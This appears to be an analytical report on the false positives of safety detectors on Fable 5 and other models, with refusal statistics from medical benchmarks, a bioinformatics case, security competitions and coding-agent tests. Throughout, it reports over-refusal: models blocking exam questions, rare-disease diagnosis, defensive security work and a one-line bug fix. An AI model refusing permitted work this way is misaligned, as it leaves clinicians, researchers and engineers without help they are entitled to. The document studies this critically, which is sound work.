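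Part of their reasoning is that a model's refusal is only one of several barriers. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' orders, institutions oversee dangerous experiments, and turning a pathogen into a weapon is hard in practice. Where these other barriers are strong, a developer can loosen the detector. The harmless half of the benchmark comes from research published in peer-reviewed journals, so a model that refuses one of those tasks is applying a stricter rule than the journals do. The researchers work at American Wetware and LatchBio. LatchBio makes data-analysis software for biologists, so it has an interest in models that answer biologists' questions, much as Anthropic has an interest in releasing its models early.

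Anthropic's written policy on cybersecurity already includes the principle. When Fable 5 returned in July, the company published the four categories its cyber detector is meant to distinguish. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Benign uses include secure coding, log analysis and taking apart existing malware to see how it works. Low-risk dual use is more useful for defence than for attack and includes scanning publicly accessible systems. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing, writing exploits and moving from one compromised machine to the next.

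Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate work from harmful work in the high-risk category: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Fable 5 cannot check either, so the detector is meant to block the whole category until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. Anthropic has since moved further towards basing access on who the user is. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals can apply for three levels of access, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers its most capable model for cybersecurity and life sciences research to vetted organisations.

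Two parts of the cyber policy don't depend on the user. Some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as ways of evading antivirus software, stay prohibited on Fable 5. The limit on finding vulnerabilities depends on what other AI models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many widely available models could also find, since defenders gain more than attackers when someone discovers and reports a flaw, but to be blocked from finding flaws that only top experts could otherwise identify. Under this standard, the same request from the same user can become acceptable as other models improve. A detector would probably struggle to apply the standard reliably, because a programmer who asks a model to look for bugs does not yet know how obscure they are.

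Authorisation may also work less well in biology than in security. The owner of a computer system can give a penetration tester permission to attack it, and the owner bears most of the risk. If a dangerous pathogen escapes or someone misuses it, the harm falls on people who never agreed to the work. A university can confirm a virologist's credentials and that a committee approved the experiment, but it cannot consent for those people. This is one reason to keep a core that nobody may access, as Marshall and colleagues propose, even in a system that otherwise bases access on who the user is.

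### The complaint on behalf of honest users

Many of Fable 5's critics proposed no alternative scheme but thought the filters mainly hurt people who meant no harm. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, wrote in a post reproduced by Reece (2026) that restricting harmless research and using filters so sensitive that they often block medical questions was "deeply wrong". He added that Anthropic had benefited from open research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, the day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

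Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, mainly argues that all technologies are dual use, so that label alone does not justify restricting one. The biologist wrote it while Fable 5 was offline in June and aimed it at government regulation as well as at the detector. In the biologist's view, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to show that its harms outweigh its benefits to an unusual degree. Anthropic has published results from its biological risk tests but not the tests themselves, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has met that standard.

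The biologist therefore examined a benchmark that Anthropic makes available, BioMysteryBench, and reports several errors in it. One question, for example, asks which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes in the dataset are from mice. The biologist infers that the company may have been equally careless with its private tests. This is weak evidence, as the biologist partly concedes, because the biologist has not seen the private tests or checked every public question. It is also normal to withhold such material. Wintermute and colleagues keep most of their tasks under restricted access, and Marshall and colleagues do not name one dangerous theme that most models answered freely.

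The post's second argument is that biology advances slowly because even a brilliant reasoner has to wait for experiments. Dangerous abilities would then emerge gradually, so society would have time to respond and would not need to block answers in advance. (The post draws much of this account from essays by the founders of Mechanize, its sponsor, which builds training environments for AI coding agents.) But slow experiments would hold back drug developers as well as weapon makers, so a wrongly blocked answer would set medicine back less than the critics suggest. The biologist expects frontier models to save millions of lives eventually, so the premise cannot be that AI makes little difference in the laboratory.

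Anthropic's reply to the complaint that filters punish honest people is that they would obey a ban that existed only in its terms of service, and attackers would not. Fortune (2026) reports that the company defended its restriction on frontier AI work this way, saying that enforcement through safeguards "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The same reasoning applies to biology and cybersecurity, as long as the detector stops those actors.

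### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on questions that evidence can help to answer:

- **How often do detectors misfire, and on whom?** Anthropic's case is easiest to accept if false positives are rare and spread among people who hardly notice them. It is harder to accept if they fall mostly on doctors, vaccine researchers and network defenders, who would have to respond if an attack came.
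- **How much protection does extra width add?** If nearly all the danger lies in a small core, as Marshall and colleagues believe, blocking the surrounding biology gains little. If capable attackers approach the core through ordinary-looking research, a wider detector may catch them earlier. It may also do little more than send them to another company's model.
- **How many false blocks is one missed misuse worth?** Anthropic treats the possible harm as catastrophic and the cost of a fallback as modest. The anonymous biologist considers the catastrophe unproven and the lost research serious. Two people could agree on every error rate and still set different thresholds.
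- **Does the user know that the detector fired?** A scientist who sees a notice can rephrase the question, turn to another model or apply for access. One who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it.
- **Can a developer verify the right people?** SecureBio's middle set depends on this as much as any scheme that judges the user does. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that intent is harder to verify than identity. If verification fails, a developer has to refuse that set to every virologist or open it to everyone.

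## How often biology detectors block medicine and bioinformatics

Medical test questions are a good check on a biology detector because they resemble what doctors and students ask every day and their answers are already in the literature. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 on 6,845 of these questions in July, the month before Anthropic retrained its detector. The model refused 1,945 of them, or 28%.

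The questions came from eight benchmarks, four with text only and four with images. The researchers gave the same questions to two older Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and to OpenAI's GPT-5. They asked each question once, without worked examples or standing instructions, and marked the answers against fixed keys rather than using another AI model as a judge. They also counted refusals separately, whereas most evaluations count them as wrong answers.

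| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Fable 5 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 222 (17.4%) |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe, based on a research abstract | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) |
| MedXpertQA Text | Specialist board exam questions | 2,450 | 305 (12.4%) |
| RareBench | Diagnosing a rare disease from a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 1,115 (99.4%) |
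| MedXpertQA MM | Specialist questions with clinical images | 400 | 32 (8.0%) |
| PathVQA | Questions about images of diseased tissue | 171 | 71 (41.5%) |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Questions about X-rays and other scans | 429 | 0 |

None of the other three models refused more than 0.4% of the questions on any of the four text benchmarks, and GPT-5's rate was 0.0% on all of them. Opus 4.8 is the most useful comparison because it already ran Anthropic's older, narrow filter for chemical and biological weapons. Its low refusal rate shows that this filter explains almost none of Fable 5's refusals. Nearly all of them probably come from the much wider biology and chemistry detector that Anthropic added for Fable 5.

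The 28% average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. RareBench alone supplied 57% of the refusals, and without it the average is 14.5%.

Refusals also made the model look worse at medicine than it was. On MedQA, Fable 5 scored 79.7% when refusals counted as errors, the lowest of the four models, but it was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered. Most of the 258 questions it refused or got wrong were easy, since the other three models all answered the same 215 of them correctly.

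### Basic science and clinical medicine

Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam covers the science that students learn before they treat patients, such as anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, and the later steps cover patient care. Step 1 questions made up 92.3% of Fable 5's refusals on MedQA but 45.1% of the questions it answered. Those shares imply that it refused about 205 of the 679 Step 1 questions (30%) and about 17 of the 594 others (3%).

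Okonkwo and colleagues found the same split on MedXpertQA MM, which categorises questions differently. "Basic Science" questions made up 62.5% of the refusals there, against a baseline share of 13.6%. If that baseline refers to answered questions, as it does for MedQA, the model refused about 29% of the basic science questions and 4% of the rest. Many of the refused questions opened with a patient's case but were really about the structure of an antibody, the action of a drug on a receptor or the electrical activity of the heart.

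This test sent every question separately. A 30% rate would have a larger effect in the Claude apps, where a flag moves the whole conversation to the weaker model. If a student worked through 40 Step 1 questions in one chat, and each had an independent 30% chance of being flagged, Fable 5 would answer about the first two on average, and the weaker model would answer the rest.

School biology questions were blocked even more often. In June, an unnamed tester ran 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam collection through Claude Code and posted the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and asked only for the letter of the answer. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

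The tester chose the subjects to separate three kinds of content. Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics had no plausible connection to any restricted subject, and Fable 5 blocked none of these 45 questions. High-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine were ordinary coursework near the restricted area, and Fable 5 blocked 15 biology questions, 9 chemistry questions and 8 medicine questions. The detectors might be expected to target the last two subjects, virology and computer security. Fable 5 blocked 11 of the 15 virology questions and none of the 15 computer security questions.

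The blocked questions included a biology question about natural selection in giraffes, a chemistry question about how many phases (such as solid, liquid and gas) can exist together in a mixture of three substances, and a medical question about how long muscles take to restore their energy supply after intense exercise.

The test is too small to support all of its conclusions. The tester emphasises that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but the gap is only four questions. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. The overall rate of 36% applies only to this choice of subjects. But Fable 5 blocked 32 of 45 coursework questions and none of 45 unrelated ones. That difference is far too large to be chance, and it agrees with the split that Okonkwo and colleagues found in a much bigger sample.

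The results also describe the detector only at the time of the test, as the tester warns. Anthropic can change a detector without changing the model. The changed response to Understanding AI's protein question suggests that it was probably doing so in June.

Claude Code returned each block as an error that stopped the request, with a message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. A student asking about giraffes would find that message puzzling. The tester notes that in software where one AI agent starts others, a single error of this kind can halt the whole job.

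### Near-total refusal on rare diseases

In RareBench, a model lists the ten most likely diagnoses for a patient's symptoms. Doctors have good reason to want this help because most rarely see any particular rare disease. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and six of the other seven produced an answer that the researchers could score. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused none, and their first suggestion was right in 21% to 28% of cases.

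Okonkwo and colleagues suspected that the wording of their prompt had caused some of the refusals. They had described the model as a "clinical decision support system" helping a specialist with a rare disease case, and had called the symptoms a phenotype (the observable traits that result from a person's genes and environment). They resubmitted the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer prompt, in which they said only that a patient had certain clinical features and asked for the most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 answered 104 and refused the other 1,011.

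The paper breaks the refusals down by the four collections from which RareBench takes its cases. It presents these figures as results from the original prompt, but the numbers show that they come from the second run. The cases in the four collections add up to 1,115, which is the number resubmitted, and the refusals add up to 1,011. The original prompt left only seven cases unrefused in the whole benchmark, so it could not have produced a collection in which half the cases got answers. The corrected breakdown is:

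| Collection | Cases resubmitted | Still refused | No longer refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 622 (99.7%) | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 315 (85.4%) | 54 |
| MME | 40 | 34 (85.0%) | 6 |
| HMS | 82 | 40 (48.8%) | 42 |
| All | 1,115 | 1,011 (90.7%) | 104 |

The refused RAMEDIS cases were nearly all severe metabolic disorders that children are born with, such as phenylketonuria, in which the body cannot break down a component of protein. The HMS cases that got answers were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults, such as lupus. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that the type of disease is the best predictor of a refusal, and the table supports them. But the correction changes what this pattern means, because under the original prompt Fable 5 refused almost everything, whatever the disease. The type of disease mattered only once the wording was less technical.

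The correction also affects Okonkwo and colleagues' warning to doctors that rewording a request will fail about nine times in ten. That rate is true of the benchmark as a whole, but rewording worked for 42 of the 82 HMS cases and only 2 of the 624 RAMEDIS cases. Rewording would therefore have had a fair chance of working for a rheumatologist but almost none for a specialist in childhood metabolic disease.

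Luck is unlikely to explain the 104 new answers, because the original prompt got a usable answer in fewer than 1 case in 100. The plainer prompt removed both the clinical role and the words "phenotype" and "rare disease", and either change could have helped. Anthropic might also have adjusted the detector between the two runs.

Okonkwo and colleagues also rule out some explanations too confidently. For example, they checked whether the detector reacted to symptom lists that included a code for early death. Fable 5 refused 100% of the cases with such a code and 98.6% of those without, and they rejected the idea because the rates were so close. But both rates come from the original prompt, which led to so many refusals that no two groups could differ by much. The seven cases that Fable 5 did not refuse all lacked the code, which would happen by chance only about once in 290 times. The same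 objection applies to their test of whether the detector reacted to descriptions of biological mechanisms. Repeating both tests on the second run would be more informative, because that run has 104 answers.

Another possible explanation is that doctors often describe metabolic disorders by the levels of particular chemicals in blood or urine, so their symptom lists may read more like biochemistry than those for lupus do. Nobody has tested this. Results also varied within a single disease. Fable 5 answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and refused the third, though all three came from the same collection.

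### Whether the detector caused the refusals

Okonkwo and colleagues used the Messages API, which is documented to block flagged requests without a fallback by default. This is consistent with their finding that the API named Fable 5 as the responding model in all 1,945 refusals. But because Anthropic had said that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, the researchers took this as a sign that the fallback was not working as documented, and they doubted that the safeguard Anthropic had described was responsible for the refusals.

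They also thought the blocked questions were too far from the stated target. Anthropic's launch example, predicting whether a virus's shell will assemble, has little in common with a licensing exam. But Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology at launch, so most of the Step 1 refusals followed the policy of the time, and the test measured how broad that policy was more than how accurate the detector was. Given that policy, it is more surprising that about 70% of the Step 1 questions got through than that the rest were blocked.

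The form of the refusals is also evidence that a detector caused them. Of the 305 refusals on MedXpertQA Text, 266 were empty, which suggests that the detector fired before the model had written anything. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, as expected if a detector reading the model's output had cut the answer off. The API's category field could have shown whether a detector was responsible, but Okonkwo and colleagues do not list it among the data they recorded.

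The benchmarks are limited evidence about real medical work. Each figure comes from a single run, and exam questions are neater than a doctor's notes. The researchers did not test some fields, including genomics and mental health. They also did not let the model reason at length before answering, which could change how often a detector that reads the output fires.

### A sequencing tool in another programming language

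The clearest evidence for bioinformatics is a single case. Rob Patro wrote and maintains salmon, a widely used program that analyses RNA-sequencing data. Cells copy active genes into RNA molecules called transcripts, and salmon estimates how much of each transcript a sample contains. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes his attempt to use Fable 5 to move salmon from C++ to Rust, a newer programming language.

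He had already moved several of his laboratory's other programs to Rust, mostly with Opus 4.6 to 4.8, and that had gone fairly smoothly. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, he wanted to see how it compared. He wrote a detailed description of the job, with instructions for doing it and testing the result, and submitted it in "plan" mode, in which the model drafts a plan before changing any code. Fable 5 immediately rejected the request on safety grounds and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8.

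Moving a program from one language to another is a software engineering problem. The biology stays the same, and the new version should produce the same results as the old one. But it is hard to describe the program salmon without mentioning RNA, transcripts and sequencing, and these words were probably enough to trigger a detector set to catch most of biology. Even if Patro had disguised them in his request, they would still have appeared throughout the code that the model had to read.

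The block did not stop the project, and Patro has since released the Rust version as salmon 2, which he says already does more than the C++ one. His immediate loss was the time he spent on the description and the chance to try the stronger model. That is modest, but his request was about as far from weapons as bioinformatics gets. He gives the block as his first reason for thinking Fable is not useful for research-level computer science.

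One case can't establish a rate, but it shows that the detector could flag software that processes biological data as well as biological questions. Bioinformaticians spend much of their time on such software. If the detector treated their programs as it treated salmon, they would have been unable to use Fable 5 for most of their programming as well as their biology.

### The update of 7 August

Anthropic announced a new version of the biology detector on 7 August, about two months after launch. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the detector's rules to specify in detail which benign uses were exempt. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then retrained the detector on new data produced from the revised rules. They also checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. By then, Anthropic had also replaced Opus 4.8 with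 Opus 5 as the fallback for biology.

In Anthropic's own testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%. The company expects the difference to be clearest for everyday health questions and education, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms or learning biology. It also expects clinicians to get more help.

The 85% combines two changes. Anthropic moved the boundary, so the detector no longer blocks much of the probably harmless material it used to block as a safety margin. Anthropic also says the detector has become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. The company has not separated the two effects, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the detector is.

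Unless the new detector misses dual-use requests that the old one caught, at least 85% of the old detector's biology fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic's August policy allows Fable 5 to answer. These false positives were a serious drawback, though one that Anthropic had knowingly accepted.

An average cut of 85% does not necessarily help every user. Suppose virologists accounted for 10 of every 100 biology fallbacks before the update. If their fallbacks stayed at 10 while everyone else's fell from 90 to 5, the total would still drop by 85%. An uneven drop like this is likely, because Anthropic kept the restrictions on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

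The announcement is less clear about bioinformatics. Estimating RNA levels is part of professional biology research, for which Anthropic says the model is not yet usable, but it is not virology, toxicology or molecular design, and it is not obviously dual-use. A researcher in Patro's position would have to submit the request to find out whether it is blocked.

Press coverage of the update adds little firm evidence. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that users had complained that benign requests triggered the detector and that sessions stopped mid-task. One person joked after the update that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Rerunning RareBench would be a better way to check the update. Anthropic meant to allow clinical support such as diagnosis from symptoms, so the refusal rate should now be far below 99.4%. If it were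 still high, especially for metabolic disease, the new rules would not be working as intended.

### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and other developers' models

Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, even though it judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, the capability that worries it most. Anthropic holds that judgement "with some uncertainty", so the wide detector is partly a precaution in case the judgement is wrong. Fable 5.2, released in November, also has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

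Anthropic has published medical results for Fable 5.1 with its detectors switched on, but it's hard to tell from them how often the detectors fire. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 patient conversations graded against expert-written criteria, Fable 5.1 scored 66.7%. Opus 5, which answers when the biology detector blocks Fable 5.1, scored 67.1% by itself. On HealthBench Professional, which uses 525 physician-written conversations, Fable 5.1 scored 74.2% and Opus 5 scored 73.4%. The two models' scores are so close that the combined score would be about the same whether the detector fired on almost none of the conversations or on most of them.

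For bioinformatics and protein design, Anthropic reported scores for Mythos 5.1, not Fable 5.1. These scores show what the model can do for a vetted laboratory. A scientist using Fable 5.1 might get the same answers or Opus 5's answers, depending on how often the detector fires.

Stephen Turner, who writes the newsletter Paired Ends, asked Fable 5.2, the newest version, for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers and let it choose the subject (Turner 2026, *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*). In about 15 minutes it built a web page that writes a sentence as DNA, simulates the short, error-prone fragments a sequencing machine would read, and tries to reassemble them. These are standard ideas in bioinformatics, and no detector stopped the model from writing the code. Turner still warns that anyone doing real biology with it will "likely hit a guardrail".

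Turner's example fits the August policy reasonably well, since a teaching toy about DNA sequencing is close to the educational uses that Anthropic wanted to unblock. But his request never mentioned biology, whereas Patro's was about a working research tool, so Turner's success doesn't show that Patro's request would now get through. His warning about real work is also only an impression.

Comparisons with other companies are limited. GPT-5's rate of 0.0% on all four text benchmarks shows that a developer can offer a capable model without blocking exam questions or the diagnosis of rare diseases. It doesn't show that OpenAI's detectors are more accurate, because they may cover less of biology. GPT-5 is also an old model, and OpenAI has more reason to restrict its stronger successors.

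As part of its tests of Fable 5.1's sibling, Anthropic also ran two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on BioMysteryBench, where a model has to analyse raw biological data to find out, for example, which virus infected a sample. On the problems that human experts could solve, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.6%. If Anthropic counted refusals as failures, the developers' detectors blocked at most about 14% and 16% of the attempts, and the true shares may be close to zero. Both companies have since released newer models, and a public benchmark score would not show how those models handle a virologist's everyday questions.

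## How often cyber detectors block defensive work and ordinary programming

In June, Fable 5's biology detector by design blocked requests on nearly all of biology. The cyber detector was narrower from the start because Anthropic wanted network defenders to keep using the model. In July, Anthropic published four categories of request and what the detector should do with each, so anyone can check a particular block against them.

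| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Programs that wipe data, phishing that delivers malware, hijacking internet traffic routes | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Escaping from a virtual machine, gaining extra privileges on a system, testing the security of industrial controls | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy |
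| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services an organisation exposes to the internet, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, setting up firewalls, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an intrusion, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

By this standard, a detector misfires when it blocks benign work but follows the policy when it blocks prohibited or high-risk work. Blocks on low-risk work are harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't say how large the "large fraction" is. A researcher whose scan of a public website triggers a fallback can't tell whether the detector made a mistake.

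One job can also fall into several categories. Someone investigating a break-in reads the logs and takes the intruder's malware apart, both of which are benign. To confirm how the intruder got in, they may need to reproduce the exploit, which is high-risk. Debugging malware is prohibited, and may be hard for a detector to distinguish from taking the same malware apart.

### Reports from defenders

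Security professionals began complaining as soon as Fable 5 came out, and TechCrunch collected some of their complaints in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). The detectors probably misfired when they blocked Valentina Palmiotti's blog post and Matt Suiche's request for secure code, because security news and secure coding are both on the benign list. The notice users saw mentioned "cybersecurity or biology topics", so they couldn't tell from it which detector had fired.

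A more detailed case, from November, appears in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), where a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to their own product. Claude found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it during the repair. Fixing an identified flaw is benign under the July policy, and Anthropic repeats in an October help page that all users may patch known issues. The block was therefore a misfire, and a bad one, because the engineer knew about the flaw but lost the model's help in fixing it.

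The same engineer has a second complaint, which the policy treats differently. When someone publishes code for a new exploit, the engineer wants to know whether an attacker could adapt it for use against the company's services, but Claude refuses to help. Here the detector is probably working as intended, because according to the help page, safeguards may interrupt "exploit validation". The engineer has a legitimate reason to ask, but anyone pretending to own the services could claim the same reason.

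The help page gives the same warning about malware analysis, although Anthropic had listed malware reverse engineering as benign in July. An analyst would lose the same work whether Anthropic changed its mind about what to block or is warning users about false positives it has not managed to remove.

The evidence on incident response is anecdote and expert opinion. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow security teams down during live incidents while their adversaries work without constraints. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes limits that hinder both network defenders and people who research attacks. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are leading security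 vendors to combine several models and run open-weight ones on their own machines. These reports make it likely that restrictions seriously hinder some teams, but they don't show how often a responder's request fails.

### Refusals at a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often older AI models refused defensive requests. It analysed 2,390 exchanges in which students asked models for help during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open model Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

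| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The study tested models from 2024 and examined what they wrote, not the behaviour of separate detectors, so its rates don't carry over to Fable 5. It also counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. The ranking is still informative because Anthropic now lists nearly all of this work as benign. System hardening, which is about as purely defensive as security work gets, had the highest refusal rate.

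Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues then tried to predict refusals from the text. Predictions based on these words and on claims of authorisation were barely better than chance, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models were apparently reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests, so avoiding a few words would not reliably help a defender.

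Students who said that they were on the defending team or had permission had 21.8% of their requests refused, against 11.6% for the others. When the researchers removed these statements from the same tasks, the rate fell to 13.7%. A plausible reason is that attackers often make such claims in jailbreaks, so a model may learn to refuse requests that contain them. The study also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both alarming words and a claim of authorisation, but this figure deserves less weight because the published percentages imply that only about ten exchanges had both.

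Anthropic's policy distinguishes legitimate high-risk work by who is doing it and with what permission. The competition results suggest that typing this information into the prompt is a poor way to supply it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, would ignore stated intent altogether. They judge the technical substance of a request on five points:

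- how much it contributes to an attack
- how much harm the attack could do
- how technically complex the request is
- how much it helps defenders
- how often legitimate users are likely to need it

The last two points are unusual because they take into account the harm done by a refusal. Under this scheme, a developer could allow a common defensive request even if it mentioned exploits throughout. The scheme would not help a penetration tester whose request is technically identical to an attacker's.

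### The retraining of June 2026

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a cyber detector retrained to catch the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported. According to Anthropic, the detector blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

On security grounds alone, the trade may have been a poor one, since Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The 99% figure also covers only one technique and doesn't measure how many other harmful requests the detector catches. But Fable 5 was offline under export controls at the time, so Anthropic had more than security to consider.

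Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new detector flags. Mercor, a company that runs AI benchmarks, had tested Fable 5 in June and tested it again after its return. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives the share of tasks that the model completed on a single attempt:

| Type of work | June version | Re-released version |
|---|---|---|
| Software integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
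| Debugging from telemetry, the logs and measurements of a running system | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional services tasks for agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The score on professional services barely changed, which suggests that the model itself had not got worse. Mercor attributes the drop in the debugging score to the new detector. If Mercor is right, the detector caused at least 19 of every 100 debugging attempts to fail. It probably flagged more than 19, since Opus 4.8 would still have solved some of the flagged tasks.

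Fable 5's average score across the two software categories fell from 65.5% to 54.8%, while Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. The re-released version thus lost about half of its lead over the cheaper model. Mercor gives no count of flags, so its explanation is an inference from the timing and pattern of the results. The explanation is consistent with Anthropic's warning about debugging, which the company's policy treats as benign. It is unclear why telemetry in particular would be affected, but production logs are full of failed connections and unexpected inputs, which may look like traces of an attack.

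### OpenAI's rerouting in February 2026

OpenAI had faced a similar problem a few months earlier with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, published on 5 February 2026, it warned that while it adjusted its monitors, they might affect developers and security professionals. It gave "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request, because the answer could help someone patch the code or attack it.

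OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber abilities. This could affect people doing security work or work that resembled it, and OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers might occasionally flag activity unrelated to security. It expected them to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but did not say how many users were rerouted, or how many of those were rerouted by mistake.

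OpenAI applied checks to whole accounts, so if the monitors flagged a programmer's account by mistake, the programmer might get the older model even for unrelated work. To regain GPT-5.3-Codex, the programmer could join OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which required proof of identity. The company recognised that this would not suit everyone and said it planned to check individual requests rather than whole accounts in most cases.

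Not all users learned of the switch. When OpenAI wrote the page, only the latest alpha version of Codex CLI, its command-line programming tool, displayed a notice. OpenAI promised to add the notice to its other tools within days. Programmers using the API could check their request logs for the name of the model that responded. Other users might have noticed only that the answers had got worse. OpenAI asked users to report wrongful rerouting through a feedback command, and the page describes better notices and narrower checks as work in progress.

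By the summer, OpenAI's safeguards were cutting off individual responses from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Independent tests recorded how often this happened and how often similar blocks affected Anthropic's models.

### Flags on coding agents

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding agents cope with an organisation's security restrictions. The researchers ran twelve models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software, repairing a code repository and recovering the password to an archive. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 801 trials. The researchers left Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on because customers use it that way.

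Opus 4.8 wrote at least one response in about 221 of Fable 5's trials (27.6%). Anthropic reported 20.9% for the same benchmark in its system card. The researchers' software dates from around mid-July, so they probably tested the retrained cyber detector. The retraining and the researchers' restrictions on the agents could each account for part of the difference.

Long tasks seem to have been affected more often. Opus 4.8 took part in 27.6% of trials but handled 29.9% of all requests, so the affected trials must have contained more requests than average. Both models contributed to more than half of the affected trials, so a customer who looked only at the finished program could not tell which model had written a given part.

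Anthropic no doubt intended some of these fallbacks. Terminal-Bench includes tasks named "vulnerable-secret" and "break-filter-js-from-html", which look like exercises in attacking software. Across all companies' models, safeguards issued 98 outright refusals, on just 16 tasks, and these two tasks were among the four most affected. But even if Fable 5 had fallen back in all nine trials of each of those 16 tasks, that would explain only 144 of its 221 affected trials. At least 77 must have come from the other 73 tasks, on which no model received a refusal, so Fable 5 switched models in at least 12% of its trials on those tasks. The biology detector probably caused a few of these switches, since the benchmark includes tasks on assembling DNA.

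The refusals had little effect on overall scores. Without the added restrictions, they caused 1.3% of the five affected models' trials to fail and lowered no model's success rate by more than 2.2 percentage points. Their effect depended partly on the software around the model. OpenAI's safeguards flagged GPT-5.6 Sol in 43 trials, but its programming tool retried automatically, and 25 of those trials ran to completion. Claude Code did not retry, so all 39 flagged Opus 5 trials ended at the refusal. OpenAI's safeguards also stopped some attempts at a task while letting identical ones proceed, so retrying helps honest users but would also help attackers.

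Davidovich and colleagues also tested whether restricting an agent leads to more flags, since an agent that keeps trying to get past restrictions might look like an intruder. They counted 28 refusals with no restrictions, 41 under the middle policy and 29 under the strictest, so refusals did not rise steadily with strictness. Refusals depended much more on what the agent was working on than on how often the system denied it something.

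The mix of tasks matters even more in *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for vulnerabilities in mobile software and an automatic probe checks whether they succeeded. The next table shows its results alongside those from Terminal-Bench. All figures except those in Fable 5's row are for outright refusals.

| Model | Terminal-Bench trials affected | *MobileCybench* runs affected |
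|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (fallbacks) | 27.6% | No figure |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 42.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4% | 0% |

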